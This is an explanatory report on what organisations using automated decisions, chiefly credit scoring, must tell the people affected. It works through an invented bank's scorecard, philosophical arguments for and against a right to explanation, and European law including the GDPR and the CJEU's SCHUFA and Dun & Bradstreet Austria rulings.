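# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect: what should be disclosed, and when an explanation is adequate

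## What is an automated decision, and what forms can an explanation take?

Banks, employers, insurers and public authorities use software to help decide who gets a loan, which job applicants get an interview, what a driver pays for insurance and whether an account stays open. An *automated decision* is one in which a computer program produces the outcome, or a figure that largely determines it. The *decision subject* is the person the decision concerns. The *decision-maker* is the organisation that makes the decision with the program's help and is responsible for it. Since the European Union approved its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over what the decision-maker should tell the decision subject. They sometimes misunderstand each other because "explanation" can mean things as different as a list of a bank's lending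 rules and a sentence about one person's late payments.

### From data to a decision

The organisation starts with data about a person, such as an application form or payment records. It condenses the data into *features*, the individual pieces of information that a model takes as input. For example, it might condense bank statements into the feature "two late payments in the past year". The model, a formula or program that developers have usually fitted to the records of past customers, turns the features into a *score*. A *threshold*, or cut-off, then turns the score into a yes or a no. In lending, the score predicts how likely the person is to repay. The threshold is a business choice about how much risk to accept, so data about the applicant can't explain why the lender set it at that level.

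Consider an invented bank that scores loan applicants like this:

> Score = 500 + 0.04 × monthly income in euros − 3 × debt repayments as a percentage of income − 25 × late payments in the past year + 5 × years at the current address (counting at most 10)

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 480. One applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, spends 40% of it on debt repayments, has paid late twice in the past year and has lived at her address for two years. Her income adds 100 points to the starting 500, her debts take off 120, her late payments take off 50 and her address adds 10. She scores 440, so the bank refuses her.

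Real scorecards can look much like this. SCHUFA, the central private credit bureau in Germany, describes its new score as the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a consumer-finance guide, prints the whole table. A clean payment record earns 264 points, a running mortgage earns 55, and the twelve maximums add up to 999. According to SCHUFA's *Age of the current address*, time at the current address earns nothing for the first seven months, 63 points in the tenth year and 94 from the twentieth. Income is not among the criteria, but Jäger notes that banks often check it themselves. One company's score can therefore be a single feature in another company's decision, and a refused applicant may need explanations from both.

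Many models have no formula short enough to fit in a letter. A machine-learning system may combine hundreds of features through thousands of fitted values, and extracting reasons from it is a technical problem in itself. Anyone can check the invented bank's stated reasons against its loan formula, but with an opaque model it is much harder to establish an explanation's *faithfulness*, meaning how closely the stated reasons match what actually produced the decision.

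### Who uses the system, and who only hears the result

The person who wants an explanation has often never used the system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the roles people can have around a machine-learning system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors use those outputs to make decisions, and decision subjects are affected by the decisions. A driver using a route-planning app has all three roles. In the loan scenario, different people hold them: the employee at the counter is the operator, the senior staff who decided what should follow from each score are the executors, and the applicant is only a decision subject. A defendant whose bail depends partly on a risk score is also only a decision subject, while the judge is the user. The scheme also includes the people whose records trained the model. *Solving the Black Box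 Problem* (2019) applies it to a loan and puts earlier applicants in this group, since the model uses what it learned from their repayment histories to assess the new applicant.

Some writers on explanation still call the applicant an "end user". *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, uses the term for a customer who applies to a firm, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses it in arguing that formulae and numeric weights are of no use to the person whose credit is at stake. The label suggests the wrong needs. A loan officer sees hundreds of scores, can learn when to distrust them and may be able to try other inputs, whereas the applicant sees one letter and has to work out whether to object or what to change. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, pointed out that researchers had mostly tested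 explanations on experts, such as clinicians with a diagnostic tool. Those results may not apply to applicants.

People can be involved at several points. They choose the features and the threshold, and they may also enter the data, review the score before the bank decides, or hear a complaint afterwards. Review before the decision complicates explanation the most. If an employee of the invented bank can override the score, the score of 440 explains only why the file looked weak, and an explanation of the refusal must also include the employee's reasons for letting the score stand. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, assume full automation to keep this complication out of their analysis, and they acknowledge that the assumption is often unrealistic. A person can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one, so showing that the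 model was right or wrong does not establish whether the decision was right.

It can even be unclear who makes the decision. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who decides in medicine, where software advises, a doctor recommends and the patient chooses. In credit, a human is formally in charge but simply follows the score. The European Court of Justice ruled on this problem in 2023. According to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if it decisively determines whether a firm enters into a contract.

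### The refusal letter

The bank now has to write to the applicant. It could put any of the following sentences in the letter, and each is a different form of explanation.

| Form | How it would read in her letter |
|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | We used an automated scoring system to assess your application. |
| General criteria | We score all applicants on income, debt repayments, late payments and time at the current address, and we lend to those who reach 480 points. |
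| Data used | For your score we used a monthly income of 2,500 euros, debt repayments of 40% of income, two late payments in the past year and two years at your address. |
| Principal reasons | We refused your application mainly because debt repayments take up a large share of your income and because you paid late twice in the past year. |
| Feature attribution | Starting from 500 points, your income added 100, your debt repayments took off 120, your late payments took off 50 and your time at your address added 10. |
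| Counterfactual explanation | We would have approved your application if you had made no late payments in the past year. |
| Comparison with similar cases | A past borrower with nearly the same income, debts and payment record as yours fell behind on her loan within a year. |
| Role of the AI and of any human | The system calculated your score and compared it with the threshold; an employee checked your data but had no power to change the result. |

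All of these can be true at once, but she can use them for quite different things. From the notice alone, she learns only that there is something to ask about. The data sentence lets her catch a mistake. If both late payments belong to someone else with the same name, she scores 490 without them, and the refusal was wrong. If only one of them is an error, she scores 465, and the bank would still have refused her.

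*Contestation* is challenging a decision as wrong and asking the decision-maker to reverse it. *Recourse* is what a person can do to get a better decision in future, taking the present one as correct. Huang and Grote stress that these call for different information, because most features a person can change are not ones that would make a decision objectionable. A rejected job applicant can do another internship, for example. But if a different race would have got her the interview, she needs to know that in order to object, even though she cannot change her race.

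A *feature attribution* assigns each feature a share of the score. *Principal reasons* list only the main features that counted against the applicant, without numbers. They usually make up the *adverse action notice* that United States law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) made this form popular for automated decisions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls both principal reasons and counterfactuals "feature-highlighting explanations" because they pick out a few features without disclosing the model. Much of their appeal is that a decision-maker can give them however complex the model is.

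The same paper argues that the usefulness of counterfactual explanations depends on assumptions that are easy to miss, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model will stay the same in the meantime. The applicant can clear her late payments only by paying on time until the old ones drop out of the twelve-month window, and by then the bank may have a new formula. The sentence in her letter is also just one of several true counterfactuals. Ten years at her address would have been enough, as would an income of 3,500 euros if her debt ratio stayed at 40%. But she repays 1,000 euros a month, and if that sum did not change, the ratio would fall as her income rose, and an income of 3,000 euros would be enough. A letter quoting 3,500 euros would be arithmetically correct but would give her a target 500 euros too high.

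The comparison with a past borrower is what Binns and colleagues call a case-based explanation. In their experiments, an insurer told a fictional driver about a similar customer who later had an accident. They also tried a demographic style, which gives the outcomes for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation. A person given either kind of explanation cannot tell from it which of the shared characteristics affected the result.

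The table leaves some things out. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The guidance is under review after a 2025 change in British data law. Its rationale and data types cover much of the refusal letter, and its responsibility type includes whom to contact for a human review, which a useful letter would surely add. The other three types mostly concern how the organisation built, tested and monitored the system, so a bank could cover them at length without mentioning this applicant's debts.

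### Criteria and reasons

*Criteria* are the factors and rules that a decision-maker applies to everyone. *Reasons* are the factors that mattered to the outcome in one person's case. Time at the current address is one of the invented bank's criteria, but whether it is also a reason for this refusal depends on the comparison. Her two years added 10 points, so they helped her compared with scoring zero. Compared with someone who has stayed ten years, she scored 40 points lower, which is her whole shortfall. Unlike a list of criteria, which needs no such comparison, a statement of reasons always contains one, whether or not the bank states it in the letter.

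*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a credit decision, a lender can describe the kinds of data it considers, the purpose of the score and the consequences of a low one. It cannot tell the applicant her score, or how her data affected it, until afterwards. The GDPR makes a similar distinction. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), organisations must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they collect the data, while an explanation "of the decision reached" appears in a recital, which is part of the preamble.

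The distinction between explanations given before a decision and those given after it is not always firm. Wachter and colleagues concede that if a decision-maker fully discloses a simple or linear model, people can in principle predict the reasons for a decision in advance. With the loan formula, the applicant could have calculated her 440 beforehand and decided not to apply. This predictability may also make a lender reluctant to publish the formula, for fear of *gaming*, which means changing what a model measures without changing what it is meant to predict. For example, someone who moves out but stays registered at a parent's address keeps the points without becoming any more likely to repay.

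An organisation can answer a question about one decision by describing the system. The ICO separates outcome-based explanations, which clarify a particular result, from process-based ones, which show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. If a bank refuses an applicant and she asks why, giving her the general criteria or an account of its fairness testing explains the system but not her refusal.

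The point table for the new SCHUFA score is public, yet people who wrote to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026 still could not tell why their rating had dropped. One had asked SCHUFA specific questions and reported getting only a general explanation. vzbv selected particularly striking cases and says they do not show how common the problem is. Part of the trouble is probably that these people were asking why their new score differed from their old one, which a table for the new score alone cannot explain. The table also may not describe the score behind a given refusal, because, according to Jäger, banks will not apply the new score before 2028.

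One complainant in Hesse asked a different question: "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The complainant already knew the criterion, and may well have known how many points they lost for it. The question is about *justification*, or whether it is defensible to judge people by this factor at all. Huang and Grote treat justification as a matter for the model as a whole, not for any single decision. SCHUFA's published answer is that people who have lived only a short time at an address have a higher risk of payment difficulties. This answer describes a group and would be the same in everyone's letter.

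## Why would anyone be owed an explanation?

When the complainant in Hesse asked what a flat has to do with finances, a lender could have replied that it lends its own money and owes nobody its reasons. Showing that explanations are useful would not be enough to answer the lender, because many useful things are not rights. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who regards rights as limits on the discretion of individuals and institutions. Such a limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone affected could reasonably reject. Defenders of a right to explanation disagree mainly about which interest it protects, while critics tend to dispute whether it is necessary or whether its burdens are acceptable.

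### Planning, objecting and having a say

Vredenburgh argues that people are owed explanations because they need them for *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities: presenting their interests and values to the people who make the rules, adjusting their conduct to those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities because nobody ever tells him the charge. Adjusting to the rules also depends on accountability, since people have little reason to spend a year building up a credit record if a stranger's missed payment can appear in it and stay there.

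On this argument, the interest is weighty only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because they either have coercive power or distribute goods that matter for justice, such as credit. The argument applies equally to institutions that use no software, such as K.'s court.

Huang and Grote report a narrower argument about planning from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). People can plan their lives only if society is regular and understandable enough for them to see how one step leads to another, and if they can correct an unfavourable result. An applicant who knows what to change can get the loan through her own actions, rather than by luck after changing three things at random. But she has to be able to act on the advice. If the bank tells her to stay at her address for eight more years, she learns something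 about the bank without gaining much control over her life.

Huang and Grote also mention Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) among those who argue from agency. The general argument is that people act on reasons and cannot weigh what they do not know. Someone who withholds the reasons for an important decision leaves another person to choose her next step without information she needs, much as a liar does. The argument supports a right to an explanation only when the missing knowledge matters to something central in the person's life and some person or organisation can supply it. A refused mortgage meets both conditions, while a song recommendation fails the first. A doctor who orders heart surgery over the telephone without giving any reasons wrongs the patient, whether the diagnosis came from software or from the doctor's own judgment.

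Perhaps evidence of wrongdoing would serve people just as well as an explanation and be easier to provide. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. Every application involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and what the friend told him was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for such cases.

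Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer, and would not see what was objectionable about the test unless the employer also said why it considered the test relevant to the job. This is persuasive about what people need in order to object, but less so about when they need it. Vredenburgh accepts that in hiring it can be enough for employers to give reasons once a suspicious pattern of rejections is discovered, and that Behm's case does not show that most labour-market decisions call for an explanation.

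Vredenburgh asks for fairly modest explanations. To help people object or have a say, decision-makers would state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To help people plan, they would state the rule and what generally leads to the result it rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Neither explanation covers how the model processed a particular person's data.

### What the public may ask of those with power

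Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, bases the duty to explain on power, and concludes that explanations are owed to a different audience, the people who must authorise that power. Organisations that use AI can shape the prospects of people who cannot shape theirs in return, and one supplier can do so in many places at once. For example, COMPAS is a commercial risk score that informs American decisions on detention before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect such decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt another definition of fairness. Lazar argues that good ends do not normally make such power permissible. Whoever holds it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, which comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it. But those people cannot meaningfully authorise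 or restrain power they cannot check.

Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. A passer-by who is ordered to pick up some rubbish cannot tell a constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. By the same reasoning, organisations with power over people must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are acting legitimately.

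Decision-makers owe an explanation mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person they have refused. They therefore do not have to send everyone an explanation, as long as they can explain a decision when asked. An explanation of the whole system is often enough. If making it public would let people game the system, decision-makers can give it to the public's representatives instead.

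Reuben Binns, who led the experiments with the fictional insurer, takes a similar position in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). According to Huang and Grote, Binns holds that rules and decisions must be justifiable by common principles, without relying on controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. A bank that counts time at an address would then have to defend the practice in terms that people who move often could also accept. Lazar objects that a good defence of a decision doesn't show how the decision-maker reached it, or whether they had the authority to make it. Besides, people may need an explanation most when a decision has no good defence.

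Much of this may not apply to a private bank. Lazar distinguishes the power officials use in the public's name, the power companies use on the public's behalf (as when platforms enforce copyright law), and ordinary market power, which the public merely permits. Refusing a loan looks like ordinary market power. Lazar still asks companies using that power to show that they have permission, but leaves open whether the procedural standards apply to them. So the argument supports explanations from a welfare office or a court much more firmly than from the invented bank. Vredenburgh's argument covers lenders more easily, because people may be unable to do without an institution whether it is public or private.

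### Does the demand go too far?

According to Vredenburgh, simple explanations may be too crude to use, detailed ones too hard to follow, and ones tailored to each person too expensive to produce. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules at a high level and that people get free help from experts. The example is an Australian system that calculated welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over fortnights, and people with seasonal work received false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct the errors without an explanation of their own case.

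But in Australia the mistake was in the rule. The invented bank's rule could be sound while the late payments on file belong to someone else, and no description of the rule would reveal that error.

Grote and Paulo, in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025), doubt that lay people could use the information. Huang and Grote (the same Thomas Grote) argue that interpreting such explanations correctly takes knowledge of statistics and of the field in question. Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as happens in medicine. Vredenburgh's free experts directly address the doubt about lay people. When Indiana tried out automated welfare applications, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which paper or signature was missing. People can evidently use an explanation when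 someone interprets it for them, but that help has to be paid for.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that a satisfactory explanation must sometimes include the reason for using a factor. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. She still does not know whether the bank counts loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it correlates with wealth, which would be harder to defend as fair. Taylor sees three obstacles to providing such reasons. With complex models, nobody may be able to identify the deciding factors reliably. Software has no reasons to give. And demanding such explanations would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the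 rich, but admits that it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy.

The first obstacle is more serious for some models than for others. The second is much weaker if the applicant asks the bank instead of the software. Someone at the bank chose to use loan history, or chose to let the model use it, and can say why. Taylor anticipates this and answers that companies usually keep such reasons to themselves, but a right to explanation would change that practice. At worst, the bank would have to admit that it uses loan history only because this improves its predictions, and the applicant could use that answer too.

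The third obstacle has more support. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that advocates of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar matters elsewhere in social and scientific policy, without good reason for the difference. They think that in most cases the right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to achieve its purpose. Zerilli and colleagues had already warned in 2019 against holding machines to a higher standard than humans, whose decisions are often opaque too.

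Lazar replies that an official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and whether she treated like cases alike, without anyone having to know what went on in her head. Organisations that use software can show the same things. The arguments from agency avoid the double standard differently, by applying the same requirement to human decision-makers. This places a larger burden on institutions, since bank managers, for instance, must give reasons too. Vredenburgh thinks institutions can meet that burden because many already do. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action.

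A further objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar accepts the example but thinks it depends on conditions that are often missing elsewhere: trials can verify the treatment, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the same result. A lender can count how many of its borrowers default, but it does not normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its interests differ from theirs. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) recommends that organisations keep some of AI's accuracy by giving it a more limited role, and avoid uses that leave people merely checking its outputs. People can then still explain the decision, even when the system that supported them is opaque.

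### Justification, recourse and contestation

Defenders and critics often have different explanations in mind. Huang and Grote's division into justification, recourse and contestation helps to sort them out, because each purpose comes with its own assumption about the refusal. For the applicant who scored 440 at the invented bank, the content might look like this:

| Purpose | Assumption | What the bank would give her |
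|---|---|---|
| Justification | None about her case; the question is whether the bank should use this model at all | How often borrowers with each score default, how well the model predicts for different groups, why time at an address counts, and who checked all this |
| Recourse | The refusal was correct | "You would reach 480 points if you cut your debt repayments from 1,000 to 665 euros a month, or if you paid everything on time for a year." |
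| Contestation | The refusal may be wrong | The date and creditor of each late payment, every other figure the bank used, and the name of someone who can reverse the decision |

Justification puts the burden of proof on the bank and its developers. Huang and Grote expect experts to test the model, and the public to be assured that the tests were done properly. Grote and Paulo's doubts do little to weaken this approach, since nobody is asking the applicant to audit default rates. Taylor's focus on outcomes also falls under justification, as does most of what Lazar wants from institutions.

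In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025), Grant, Behrends and Basl look beyond transparency and explanation to what else decision-makers owe the people they make decisions about. Huang and Grote draw on their work to argue that an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail to meet demands of fairness. So a bank could explain an unreliable score honestly and still treat the applicant unfairly.

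Huang and Grote count Dishaw among the critics who consider informed self-advocacy too shallow a ground for the right and look for something more basic. In *The right to justification* (2025), Dishaw argues that justifying a decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Test results would not be enough; the bank would have to tell the applicant that her debts and late payments counted against her, and why they should. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also argue that describing how the system works is not enough for the people it affects.

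Recourse depends on cooperation, and the applicant also has to trust that the bank's advice accurately reflects its model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that following good advice changes her real situation as well as the decision. She becomes more likely to repay, and then she gets the loan. The bank can also use its advice to influence how she lives, which some writers find paternalistic. If the late payments were never hers, the advice to pay on time for a year makes her spend that year making up for the bank's mistake.

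When an applicant contests a decision, she and the bank are opponents. She has to find the error, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision, and ask only for the first. If she can show that one of the late payments belongs to someone else with the same name, the bank should look at her file again, even though that correction alone would not get her the loan.

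Checks on outcomes can miss a mistake about one person, because a model can be accurate and fair overall and still have the wrong data about her. Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified individual decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. It is hard to know how rare they are, since people who never learn the reasons for a decision seldom discover the mistake. Wrong data, though, can be corrected without explaining the model. Huang and Grote give the example of a bank that refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. They recommend that the bank ask her to confirm what it has on file, and run the application again if something is wrong. She would still need an explanation if her data were correct and the bank was using them in a way it could not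 defend.

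## What must people be told under European law?

Under Article 15(1) of the EU's GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, whether or not a computer decided anything. A loan applicant can use this right to find a mistake in their file, such as a late payment that was actually a stranger's. If the file is correct but the applicant suspects the bank of using it unfairly, they need Article 15(1)(h), which applies only to automated decisions. It requires the organisation to also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The organisation normally has a month to answer.

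Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Organisations may take such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

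That list does not include an explanation. Only recital 71 adds one, and recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

### Did the GDPR create a right to explanation?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. They noted that the explanation is mentioned only in a recital, which is not binding, and that the European Parliament had tried to put it in the binding text but the final compromise left it in the preamble. The remaining basis for such a right was the phrase "the logic involved" in Article 15, which also appears in Articles 13 and 14. Those two articles govern what an organisation must tell people around the time it obtains their data, usually before any decision has been made. Wachter and colleagues inferred that the phrase means the same in Article 15, so that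 even someone who asks after a refusal is entitled only to a general description of the system.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, because she needs it to use her other rights, above all the right to contest the decision. A description too general to show whether there is anything to contest would not be enough. They also doubted that anyone can neatly separate an explanation of the system from an explanation of a particular decision. Wachter and colleagues had conceded this for simple models that a decision-maker fully discloses, and Selbst and Powles extended the point to any model that always gives the same output for the same input.

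Under the narrow reading, a bank could respond to a refused applicant by giving her the same leaflet it gives everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took eight years to reject that reading, and it first had to decide whom she could ask for an explanation.

### When a score is itself the decision

The word "solely" lets both the bank and the credit bureau argue that the rule doesn't apply to them when credit is refused. The bank can say that an employee signed the letter, and the bureau can say that it only supplied a score. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made the second argument to a person whom a lender had turned down. It disclosed the person's score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. It refused to name the features and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the decisions.

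The CJEU rejected that defence on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, the applicant could not demand the logic behind it from the bureau, and the bank, which she could ask, would generally not have it.

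The bureau therefore owes her the information, and it also needs one of the three permitted grounds for scoring her in this way. Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a question of fact, and the court set no percentage. If loan officers override one low score in five, it is unclear whether the bank still draws strongly on the scores, and the bank holds the records that would settle the question. The ruling also concerned a score that one firm sends to another. The court did not have to decide what happens when a bank calculates its own, as the bank in the running example does. The same reasoning ought to apply if an employee routinely lets the result stand, since the applicant is no better protected when the scoring happens in-house.

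### A refused phone contract

The leading ruling on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a phone contract worth 10 euros a month with a customer, referred to as CK, because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had automatically rated her creditworthiness as insufficient.

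CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this disclosure insufficient. The judgment became final, but D&B provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it considered the duty fulfilled. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to determine exactly what D&B should disclose.

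"Equal weighting" did not help CK because a weight sets only how much a factor can count compared with the others. Suppose a bureau converts age, sex and address into zero to ten points each and adds them up. All three have the same weight, but nobody can tell from this whether CK's address earned nine points or one, or what a better address would have earned.

A bigger problem was that D&B had apparently explained a different score from the one that led to CK being refused the contract. D&B told her that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that this information was contrary to the facts and that the actual profiling had rated her as not creditworthy.

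The Vienna court appointed an expert, who considered four items the minimum D&B had to disclose:

- the personal data about CK that D&B had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points

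So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court agreed that no one could verify the information with less. It reasoned that a company could otherwise supply false information unnoticed, which would make the right worthless. It asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only when the recipient can establish that the decision was based on it.

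### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour. In paragraphs 55 to 66, it began its reasoning about what people must be told with the purpose of telling them, much as Selbst and Powles had done. The court reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It read Article 15(1)(h) together with recital 71 and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It agreed with Wachter and colleagues that Article 15 should be read together with Articles 13 and 14, but it did not infer that an answer given after the decision may be as general as a notice given before it.

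The decision subject can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the specific result. In CK's case, D&B therefore has to explain the profiling that led to the refusal and why its result differed from the one D&B communicated to her. If the results differed because D&B never gave her the profile it had produced for the operator, she can obtain that profile under the ordinary right of access.

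The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement, so a company cannot comply by sending only the second item on the expert's list. The court also held that complexity does not relieve anyone of the duty to explain. A lender with an opaque model must therefore find a short, true account of what the model did with the person's data, even if that account is hard to get from the model.

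How much detail that takes is less certain. The English text of the judgment requires a description that lets the person understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its version makes better sense, since a list of data alone would hardly describe a procedure or a principle.

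Paragraph 62 contains the most practical guidance. For profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is a kind of counterfactual explanation, but a fuller one than the single sentence in the refusal letter. The invented bank could tell its applicant, who scored 440 and needed 480:

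| If only this had been different | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One late payment instead of two | 465 | Refused |
| No late payments | 490 | Approved |
| Debt repayments at 26% of income instead of 40% | 482 | Approved |
| Ten years at the address instead of two | 480 | Approved |

She would learn roughly how strongly each feature counted without having to work through the formula. One of these lines alone would probably not be enough. The sentence about ten years at her address is true, but a letter containing only that sentence would leave out the 170 points she lost for debts and late payments. The CJEU was describing something a national court *could* accept as clear enough to understand. It did not hold that every true counterfactual satisfies the duty to explain the principles applied.

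The CJEU gave CK less than she might have hoped for on the Vienna court's main worry. She can check whether her personal data are correct, but under the opening words of Article 15(1) rather than point (h). She has no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores, which she would need to check whether the explanation is true. If D&B claims that this material contains trade secrets or other people's data, D&B must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much she may see. European law therefore requires faithful explanations, but a person who doubts hers depends largely on officials to test it.

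### New duties for lenders, platforms and account providers

Since 20 November 2026, people refused credit have had a second way to get an explanation. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be solely automated, so the rule still applies when a loan officer signs off on the decision. On request, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Lenders must inform consumers of these rights.

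This is probably the best provision in European law for the applicant with 440 points. She does not have to prove how much the employee relied on the score, and the same article entitles her to both reasons and a review. But it is part of a directive, which operates through national legislation, so the details may differ between countries. It generally excludes mortgages and loans above 100,000 euros, and a phone contract like CK's is ordinarily not credit. The duty also falls on the lender. If a bureau's score lowered the assessment, the lender may be able to explain how it used the score but not how the bureau arrived at it. The applicant still needs the GDPR for that.

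The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) contains a similar right for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Under Article 11, workers can obtain an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment for completed work, it must give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must receive a substantiated reply within two weeks. Of the rules covered here, only this directive guarantees someone to talk to about the reasons, and that seems a real advantage for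 a courier who does not know what to put in a letter.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (2022/2065) requires a hosting service, such as a social network or an online marketplace, to send the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible, withholds payments or closes an account because it considers content illegal or contrary to its terms. This duty has applied to services generally since 17 February 2024, whether or not a decision involves automation. The statement must set out the facts the service relied on, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision.

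The reasons Article 17 requires are mostly the kind a human official would give, namely the rule someone broke and the facts that show it. A user whose account a classifier flagged learns that software was involved, but Article 17 does not specifically require the service to explain what in the post triggered the classifier. That omission may matter little where the platform has a clear rule and has identified the post. It matters more when the real basis was a statistical pattern and the stated ground is as broad as "inauthentic behaviour", although the statement must be as specific as the circumstances reasonably allow.

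### The AI Act's right to explanation

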